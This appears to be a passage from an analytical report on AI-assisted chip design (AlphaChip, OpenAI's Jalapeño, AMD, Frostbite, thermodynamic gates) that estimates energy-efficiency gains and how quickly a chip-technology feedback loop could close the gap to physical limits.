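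Critics questioned whether the method was better than existing software. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and reported in 2023 that it usually did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Igor Markov, who wrote the review of computing limits discussed earlier, also argued that the 2021 results did not hold up. Google replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the network on earlier layouts and had used far less computing power. It pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. *Nature* reviewed the 2021 paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024.

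Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU accelerators. In one of them, Trillium, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, and the wires were on average 6.2% shorter than in the engineers' layouts. If wires use half of a chip's energy and all of them became 6.2% shorter, the chip would use about 3% less energy, a gain of 0.01 orders of magnitude. The dispute therefore matters for judging the method, but it hardly affects an estimate of how efficient chips could become.

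### Rewriting arithmetic circuits

AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests select the best. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the system had improved a circuit for matrix multiplication by removing unnecessary bits. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. But the synthesis software had independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

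OpenAI's models move work from one clock tick to another, which synthesis software usually cannot do. Leiphone illustrates this with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit integers and adds up the products. The sum takes 15 additions, which can be done one after another or in four rounds, by adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. If the work takes longer than one clock tick, registers have to hold the intermediate results, and the number of bits they store depends on where the designer puts them.

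| Registers placed after | Numbers to store | Bits to store |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplications | 16 | 256 |
| The first round of additions | 8 | 136 |
| The second round | 4 | 72 |
| The third round | 2 | 38 |

Moving the registers from the first position to the third saves 184 bits of storage. But the signal must then pass through a multiplication and two additions in one clock cycle, which may require a slower clock. Reordering floating-point additions can also change how the result rounds.

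OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes improvements of this kind to the company's Jalapeño chip. According to ifeng's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), one redesigned multiplier is about 15% smaller and delivers its result after one tick instead of two. A redesigned adder is also about 15% smaller but still takes two ticks. OpenAI estimates that its models' changes reduced the cell area of the chip's matrix units by about 10% and the area of its vector units, which handle most of the other arithmetic, by about 13%.

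Tests on manufactured chips have confirmed that the new circuits work. The percentages compare their area, not their energy use, with that of earlier versions. A smaller circuit usually uses less energy because fewer gates switch. If the matrix units used 40% of the chip's power and their energy use fell in proportion to their area, the whole chip would use 4% less energy, a gain of 0.02 orders of magnitude.

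The models that began this work in early 2025 are well behind current ones. Leiphone names o3-mini and ifeng names GPT-4o.

### The work with AMD

OpenAI and AMD applied the same approach to important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which engineers had already spent years optimising. The models rewrote the circuit descriptions, then used Synopsys software to check that each block still behaved correctly and to estimate its power, performance and area. The best improvement was 14% in PPA, a measure that combines these three quantities. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the partners did about a year's worth of development in under five months.

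AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and plans to use others in later versions. It has also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on blocks of its next flagship CPU. All these figures come from design software rather than finished chips. The companies have not said how the 14% divides between power, speed and area. The figure also applies to single blocks, so if a block that uses a tenth of a GPU's power became 14% more efficient, the whole GPU would use just over 1% less power.

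Checking such changes is harder than checking arithmetic. A multiplier that finishes a tick early can cause errors if the next circuit still collects the result at the old time. The register the model removed may also have held a result while the next circuit was busy. Without it, a new result could overwrite the old one, and an ordinary test that feeds in numbers at a steady rate would not reveal the fault. Engineers therefore have to show that the old and new circuits are equivalent for every permitted sequence of inputs, including pauses and restarts.

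### How much of Jalapeño's efficiency comes from AI

OpenAI measured Jalapeño against NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 on three language models. At its most efficient setting, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, a gain of 0.18 to 0.28 orders of magnitude. This is the only measured efficiency gain in silicon among the 2026 cases, but most of it cannot come from the circuits that AI improved. Even if a 13% saving applied to the whole chip's energy, it would explain a factor of only 1.15, leaving a factor of 1.3 to 1.65 due to other causes.

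The chip's peak rates suggest one of those causes. Tom's Hardware gives Jalapeño's power as 700 watts, which makes its 4-bit peak 1.9 × 10^13 operations per joule. The GB300's dense peak is 15 × 10^15 operations per second at 1,400 watts, or 1.1 × 10^13 per joule, so Jalapeño's peak efficiency is 1.8 times as high. Jalapeño's measured advantage was slightly smaller, at 1.5 and 1.7 times, on the two models that OpenAI used to compare it with the GB300.

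Jalapeño's peak efficiency is only about 1.3 times that of the newer Rubin at 4 bits, and it is about a third lower than Rubin's at 8 bits. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run language models and gave up some of the flexibility that NVIDIA's customers need. It credits the chip's results to designing the processor, memory, network and software together.

The test may understate Jalapeño's lead for two reasons. OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, but Jalapeño, rated at 700 watts, never drew more than 550 for long. NVIDIA's chips may also have drawn less than their ratings, so using actual power would not necessarily change the ratio between the chips' results. ServeTheHome adds that the NVIDIA systems used speculative decoding, while Jalapeño did not.

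AI clearly helped to shorten the project. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest for any advanced high-performance chip of this kind. Broadcom, an experienced chip designer, turned the design into a layout ready for the factory. SemiAnalysis considers the project proof that AI speeds up chip design, but it also credits heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

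AI has also improved the software that runs on the chip. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on Jalapeño than programs by human experts. Gains like these need no new hardware, but they only bring a chip closer to its existing peak rate.

### Designing a whole processor

Improving an existing circuit keeps most of its structure. To find out whether its models could do more than this, OpenAI tested them on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors that use the RISC-V instruction set. One task was to make the existing design faster, and the other was to design the processor from only a written specification.

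The tests covered 9,881 scored runs. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Other designs earned points for the number of instructions they completed per clock cycle on hidden test programs and for their estimated clock frequency. When each run had a budget of about 112,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

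All five models that OpenAI tested scored higher when they started from the specification, partly because they had more freedom to reorganise the processor and partly because they could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some instructions. The scores are good evidence that the models are getting better at design, but they do not measure energy, so they cannot be converted into operations per joule. A design could also score higher by using up to 16 times as much circuitry.

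Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a larger task, in which the startup's AI agents developed everything in a general-purpose processor from the instruction set to the final layout. The agents began by reading research papers and building simple models to compare ideas. This work produced a 141-page proposal, which was discarded after the first version of the circuits because many of its estimates had been wrong.

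Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which are networks of nodes. Each step replaces two neighbouring nodes according to a fixed rule and affects nothing else. No node can belong to two such pairs at once, so the processor can carry out the available steps in any order or at the same time. For example, placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard takes 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of dependent steps is only 262, so about 12 steps can run at once on average.

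While a program runs, an ordinary fast processor has to work out which instructions depend on each other, and a chip with several processors has to keep their views of shared memory consistent. Interaction nets make much of the circuitry for these tasks unnecessary, which saves area and power. The computer scientist Yves Lafont introduced interaction nets in 1990, so the agents did not invent the principle, but they found new ways to build hardware for it.

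According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 programs used to test the Frostbite processor, and the AI agents could tune their designs on ten of them. Across all 25, Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of the comparison core. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports 3.83 times for the 15 programs not used for tuning, which is the better figure for programs new to the chip. The two averages imply a gain of about six times on the other ten.

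Architect Labs describes the comparison core as a modern superscalar processor that already exists in silicon. A superscalar processor can start several instructions in one tick. Downing adds that the core is in-order, so it starts instructions in the order the program lists them. The fastest processors rearrange instructions to avoid waiting, but this takes extra circuitry and energy. An in-order core is therefore a reasonable standard for efficiency, but beating it does not show that Frostbite would be faster than a leading server processor.

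Dosi (2026), in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt*, reports that the design is for a 7-nanometre process and that its results come from simulation. Some of the test programs were also much smaller than usual, including versions of three standard benchmarks that were 64 times smaller than the originals. Small programs suit a processor that keeps its data in small local memories, and larger programs might use more energy moving data to and from memory.

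Even if manufactured chips confirm the gain, it would not carry over to AI accelerators. Frostbite saves energy by removing control circuits that CPUs need for irregular programs, while accelerators already share their control circuits among many arithmetic units.

### Unfamiliar circuits and new devices

Search programs can also find designs that no engineer would draw. A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton showed this in 2024 with radio chips, in which the shape of the metal determines how signals pass through it. They trained a neural network to predict how patterns of small metal squares behave, which is much faster than solving the physical equations for each pattern. A search program then used these predictions to find patterns that met a given specification.

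This took minutes rather than weeks, and the results looked random. Sengupta said people could not really understand the shapes, but that the shapes could work better than conventional ones. The program also produced some designs that did not work, so engineers still had to check its output. The gains were in radio performance, such as the range of frequencies a circuit could handle, and do not translate into operations per joule. The chips used ordinary transistors and metal layers.

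Whitelam's simulated logic gates are a different kind of device, a form of thermodynamic computing. The gate that erases a bit has one unit that stores the bit and ten that control it. A genetic algorithm chose how strongly the units affect each other.

1. The algorithm starts with 50 devices whose connections have small random strengths.
2. It simulates each device 10,000 times and scores the results.
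3. It keeps the best five, makes 50 copies of them with small random changes, and repeats the process.

When the score depended only on reliability, the best device made no errors in a million erasures but released 846 kT of heat. Whitelam then set the algorithm to minimise heat once a device reached 99.9% reliability. This produced the device discussed earlier, which releases 77 kT including its controls, about one-eleventh as much as the first. Its error rate in the final test was 1.7 in 1,000, slightly above the target of 1 in 1,000.

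Whitelam gives 10^4 to 10^6 kT for a simple operation in CMOS, so 77 kT is an improvement of 2.1 to 4.1 orders of magnitude. But most ordinary gates do more than erase a bit. The best low-heat XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, released 1,270 kT, an improvement of only 0.9 to 2.9 orders of magnitude.

Neither device meets the standards of ordinary logic. A processor needs an error rate of about one in 10^15 operations. In the simulated device, the barrier that protects the bit is only 12.25 kT high, so noise would push the bit over it about once in 200,000 attempts. With existing thermodynamic circuits, an operation would take about a microsecond, or nearly 2,000 H100 clock cycles. The heat figures also leave out the energy needed to reset the control units before the next operation.

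### Convert the gains into orders of magnitude

After a 10% saving, the same area or energy can do 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as much work, or 0.05 orders of magnitude more. The table converts every saving this way, whatever quantity was saved.

| Case | Compared with | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip on Trillium | Engineers' layouts | Wires 6.2% shorter | 0.03 | Layouts of manufactured chips |
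| Jalapeño matrix units | Earlier versions of the circuits | 10% less cell area | 0.05 | Estimated from the design, working in silicon |
| Jalapeño vector units | Earlier versions of the circuits | 13% less cell area | 0.06 | Estimated from the design, working in silicon |
| Jalapeño, whole chip | NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 | 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt | 0.18 to 0.28 | Measured in silicon, only partly due to AI |
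| AMD's GPU blocks | AMD's optimised design | Up to 14% better PPA | 0.06 | Design software, some changes sent for manufacture |
| Frostbite, all programs | In-order superscalar core | 4.59 times the performance per watt | 0.66 | Simulation |
| Frostbite, untuned programs | In-order superscalar core | 3.83 times the performance per watt | 0.58 | Simulation |
| Whitelam's erasure gate | Version evolved for reliability alone | 11 times less heat | 1.04 | Simulation |

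These figures can't be added together, because they measure different quantities on different hardware. Even if the whole 14% on AMD's blocks were a gain in energy efficiency and applied to an entire chip, it would take about 40 such gains, compounded, to use up the factor of 200 left in silicon (log 200 / log 1.14 = 2.30/0.057 ≈ 40).

Three or four gains the size of Frostbite's would also be enough, but most of Frostbite's gain comes from removing machinery that a designer can't remove again.

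Any estimate should count faster design separately from better circuits. Doing a year's work in five months makes development 2.4 times as fast, a gain of 0.38 orders of magnitude. The next chip arrives sooner, but this doesn't add to the 0.06 orders of magnitude by which the circuits improved. Adding the two figures would mix a rate of progress with an amount.

Better circuits can also improve efficiency less than better devices can. Rewriting a circuit mainly reduces the number of transistors that switch for each operation. Ho and colleagues put the H100's transistor overhead at about tenfold, so removing all of it would improve efficiency tenfold at most, or about 18 successive gains of 14%. The other factor of 20 has to come from transistors that lose less energy, shorter wires and lower voltages. Jalapeño, AMD's GPU and Frostbite all rely on manufacturing processes that people developed,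 so their results don't measure how much AI could improve the devices themselves.

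## Forecast how quickly AI could close the gap

If the efficiency of AI chips keeps improving by 40% a year, conventional silicon will reach its limit in about 15 years. At twice that pace it would take seven or eight. Reversible and atom-scale machines have no record of progress to extend, so any date for them is a guess.

### The chip-technology loop

The main argument for a faster pace is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better chips, and those chips make possible better AI systems, which then improve the next chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate, in what they call a rough research note, that this loop could add about 2 orders of magnitude within current technology, and about 6 if hardware approached Landauer's limit.

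They distinguish this loop from two others that also increase what AI can do.

| Loop | What improves | Room, in orders of magnitude | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fewer operations for the same result | About 13 | About 3 months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | More operations per joule | About 2, or 6 near Landauer's limit | Many months to adapt factories and make chips |
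| Chip production | More chips, using more energy | About 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | Years to build factories |

The delay estimates come from Forethought, which published both analyses. The software figure starts from a future model trained with 10^29 operations, 5 orders of magnitude more than the 10^24 that Davidson and colleagues attribute to a human lifetime of learning. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, and take the midpoint. For chip production, they assume that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could raise the total supply 3,000-fold.

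Software and chip gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. With 13 orders from software, the total is 19 if chips gain 6 and 15 if they gain only 2. The overall conclusion therefore depends more on the software estimate, which is also less certain.

AI companies currently gain more computing power by adding chips than by using more efficient ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If energy efficiency grew 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power those chips draw must have grown about 1.8-fold a year.

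A single chip can also become much faster without becoming much more efficient. Rubin performs four times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 but only 1.2 times as many per joule. Only the gain per joule brings hardware closer to the energy limits, although the extra speed still helps anyone training AI models.

### Test the inputs

The baseline of 10^13 operations per joule is sound, since the best chips of 2026 come close to it at 8 bits.

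The estimate of 2 orders of magnitude combines a 16-bit gain with an 8-bit baseline. The gain is the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues calculated for the H100, and the baseline is 10^13 operations per joule. Multiplying them gives 2.1 × 10^15 operations per joule, but the limit in the CMOS model is only 1.2 × 10^15 at 8 bits. The room above the baseline is therefore about 120-fold, or 2.1 orders of magnitude instead of 2.3. Davidson and colleagues round to 2, so the mismatch doesn't change their estimate.

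The estimate of 6 orders of magnitude is much weaker. It assumes ten erasures per operation, but ordinary logic performs hundreds and has room to improve by only about 3 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who uses the higher figure is already assuming some reversible computing, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a possible further gain.

What physics permits also differs from what engineers can reach. Davidson and colleagues set aside human constraints such as regulation, and accept that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit. But they name no device that would come close to Landauer's limit. The most detailed candidates are the atom-scale machines of Drexler and of Merkle and colleagues, which nobody knows how to manufacture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, also notes that practical limits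 may fall well short of fundamental ones.

### Returns to hardware research

Whether the loop would speed up depends on how much progress each extra unit of research produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied this for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It found that maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

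The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research effort by dividing the R&D spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. It finds that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about constant. Each researcher's contribution to that growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a total fall in each researcher's contribution of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

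Forethought nevertheless expects chip progress to accelerate, because each doubling of hardware R&D has historically produced roughly five doublings of operations per dollar. The Moore's law figures are consistent with this. An 18-fold increase in effort is 4.2 doublings, and 43 years of Moore's law is 21.5 doublings of transistor count, or about five for each doubling of effort.

Progress accelerates if a doubling of research produces more than one doubling of chip performance, as long as better chips allow proportionally more research.

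1. In the Moore's law data, each doubling of transistor count made further progress harder, so keeping the same pace took about 14% more research.
2. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling chip performance doubles the amount they can do.
3. After one doubling, they can do twice as much research but need only 14% more to keep the pace. The next doubling takes 1.14/2, or 57%, as long.

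If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes 14 months and the third takes eight months. The table applies this rule to a 200-fold gain, which is 7.6 doublings.

| Assumption | Years for a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|
| No feedback, one doubling every two years | 15 |
| Feedback, with AI replacing all R&D inputs | 4.6 |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a year | 9 |
| Feedback, with extra thinking worth a third as much as extra R&D of every kind | 11 |

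The last row matters because R&D budgets also pay for equipment, materials and experiments, which AI systems cannot multiply just by thinking faster. In this calculation, progress stops accelerating if doubling only the thinking has less than about a fifth of the effect of doubling everything. Forethought accepts that returns are lower when only thinking is counted, and that they fall as technology approaches physical limits. It still estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

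That figure looks optimistic for two more reasons. First, research increased gradually in the past, whereas an AI company could expand its research within a year by running more copies of a model. Bloom and colleagues point out that doubling research that quickly would probably cause more duplicated work. Second, the historical returns refer to transistor counts and operations per dollar, which can rise without any gain in operations per joule.

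### What better design cannot shorten

Several stages of chip development take time however good the designers are.

- **Fabrication runs.** A factory builds up a chip layer by layer over months. If a run takes three months, engineers can learn from at most four successive runs a year.
- **Factories and lithography tools.** Forethought estimates that new factories take years. Better lithography machines, which print the patterns on a chip, help only after their makers have built them and installed them in factories.
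- **Materials experiments.** A new transistor material has to survive manufacture and years of use. Simulation can narrow the choice, but laboratories still have to make and test samples. Forethought expects some of these delays to be very long.
- **Yield.** This is the share of chips that work. In a simple model it equals exp(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 42% of dies the size of Rubin's would be free of defects. With three times as many defects, which is plausible for a new process, the share is 8%. Engineers raise it by making wafers, finding the faults and trying again.

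Amdahl's law shows how manufacture and testing limit the benefit of faster design. Suppose a new chip takes one year to design and another to manufacture and test. If AI cuts design to five months, the whole cycle takes 17 months instead of 24, which is 1.4 times as fast. Even instant design would only double the pace. Companies can release chips more often by overlapping generations, but then they must start each design before measuring the previous chip.

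Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI automates the quickest tasks first and then helps with slower ones. It also considers basic materials science a small part of what drives chip progress. The second claim is less convincing for the 200-fold gain still available in silicon, because a factor of at least 20 has to come from better transistors and wires, which depend heavily on materials and manufacturing.

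The fastest pace Forethought considers is a doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) every day. At that rate, silicon's 7.6 doublings would take about a week. Forethought compares this to fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. It says it is hard to know whether chip technology could improve that fast, which would require factories to make new chips in a day.

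Sites can also run short of capacity before chips reach any limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress that depends on power, cooling, networks and data centres as well as software. In one scenario, developers have twice the computing capacity they need when software first makes human-level AI possible, but a hardware shortage still delays superintelligence. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

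### Whether hardware gains are nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running AI models with shorter numbers, thinks little improvement is left. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

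He also argues that smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than the efficiency of moving data, so extra arithmetic units would sit idle, waiting for memory. He claims that linear progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. He concludes that even a superintelligent AI could not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory, though it would fill gaps in what hardware can do.

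Measurements support Dettmers's point about memory. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tracked NVIDIA's fastest data-centre chip in each year from 2007 to 2025. 16-bit arithmetic performance per watt grew by 55.4% a year, but memory bandwidth per watt by only 19.4%. They also consider it implausible that manufacturers can keep reducing the number of bits used for each number. However, they date the arrival of 16-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory in NVIDIA's chips to 2016 and 2017, so some of Dettmers's one-time features came before his supposed peak.

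His rule about exponential resources does not fit the history of chips. Between 1971 and 2014, an 18-fold increase in research effort accompanied a three-million-fold increase in transistor count. He also does not estimate how far transistors and wires are from their physical limits. His essay gives good reason to expect slower progress from redesigning present chips, but it does not show that the room for improvement in the CMOS model is gone.

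Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and that running models often uses less than 10%. He expects designing software and hardware together to bring another tenfold improvement. He adds that current models were trained on older chips, so they do not yet reflect the latest hardware.

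Recent data suggest gains of this kind are real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

But higher utilisation doesn't change a chip's peak operations per joule, so Fu can be right that existing chips could do more useful work even if Dettmers is right that the chips themselves will improve slowly. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would be a one-time fivefold gain, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and real systems won't reach 100%.

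### Check the rate

The usual rate of 40% a year comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, and refers to the energy efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic on leading accelerators. A G-fold gain at an annual rate r takes ln G / ln(1 + r) years. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes 5.30/0.336, or 15.7 years.

The next table shows how much the choice of trend matters. It includes a 150-fold gain because that is the gain remaining for the MI455X at 8 or 16 bits.

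| Trend in operations per joule | Gain per year | Years for 200-fold | Years for 150-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's fastest chips at 16 bits, 2007 to 2025 | 55% | 12 | 11 |
| Leading accelerators at 16 bits | 40% | 16 | 15 |
| H100 to Rubin at 8 bits | 28% | 21 | 20 |
| H100 to Rubin at 16 bits | 5% | About 100 | About 100 |

The first row includes a jump that manufacturers cannot repeat. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit support and matrix circuits together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Without that gain, the growth rate over the 18 years falls from 55% to about 37%, close to Rahman's figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU progress, because it compares 16-bit results on old chips with 4-bit results on new ones and so gives almost double their rate.

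The last row shows that recent progress at fixed precision has been very slow. Rahman lists an accelerator from Meta that reached 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule in 2024, slightly more than the MI455X reaches in 2026. Progress has been slow partly because the industry has focused on shorter formats. But the gain left in the CMOS model is at fixed precision, so a rate of 40% is a reasonable central assumption only if manufacturers return to improving efficiency there.

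### Silicon at 40% a year

This scenario assumes that the CMOS estimate is right, that AI helps just enough to keep the historical rate going, and that progress does not slow near the limit.

Sixteen years from the H100's launch in 2022 is 2038, but 16-bit efficiency has risen only about 1.4-fold since the launch, far less than the trend predicted. Starting from the MI455X, the remaining 150-fold gain would take 15 years, until about 2041. The CMOS estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the gain could take anywhere between 10 and 20 years.

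The best test of this scenario is how many operations per joule the next two generations of accelerators achieve at the same precision. If 16-bit efficiency again rises by only a fifth in four years, the scenario is far too fast. Commercial chips that run at much less than 0.7 volts, or have much shorter wires per transistor, would be evidence for it.

### Silicon at twice the pace

Twice the pace means about one doubling a year instead of one every two years. That is a gain of 96% a year, not 80%, because annual gains compound. At that rate, the 150-fold gain takes 7.4 years and the full 200-fold gain takes 7.9. If AI took five years to raise the pace steadily from the old rate to the new one, the 150-fold gain would take about nine years.

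This scenario assumes much more than faster circuit design. In the two-year cycle above, even instant design would barely double the pace. AI would also have to speed up manufacturing or find larger improvements for each generation. The AI-designed circuits measured so far do neither, improving parts of a chip by only 10 to 15%.

Evidence for this scenario would be a shorter time from the first specification to large-scale production, not just to tape-out. If AI systems developed a new transistor or process and a factory put it into production with good yield, that would be stronger evidence than one more reduction in the size of a multiplier circuit. If design times keep falling but new manufacturing processes arrive no sooner, the first scenario is the better forecast.

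### Reversible and atom-scale machines

The atom-scale designs are projected to improve on the MI455X by 6.6 orders of magnitude at 8 bits. At 40% a year, that improvement would take 45 years, and at twice that pace it would take 23. These figures aren't forecasts, because both rates come from an industry that already sells chips and improves them every year or two, and nobody has made an atom-scale processor.

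Reversible silicon has working chips but no trend, because the few measured savings come from chips with different designs and aims.

A forecast requires estimates of how long the first useful machine will take, how efficient it will be, and how quickly later ones will improve. Suppose the first atom-scale processor arrives in 15 years and performs 10^16 8-bit operations per joule, the practical limit for ordinary logic. Reaching 3 × 10^19 would take another 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 12 years at one doubling a year, for a total of 27 years. If the first processor took 50 years, the total would be 62 years. The result depends mostly on the wait for the first machine, and no measurements so far establish how long that will be.

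For reversible silicon, the most useful evidence would be a chip that uses at most a tenth of the energy of ordinary logic at the same speed, counting its clock and power supply, followed by a second chip that saves even more. For atom-scale machines, the most useful evidence would be a measurement of the energy a molecular gate loses, or a three-dimensional part built by a machine that places atoms. A tool that could make many such parts without errors would shorten the forecast more than a better processor design would.
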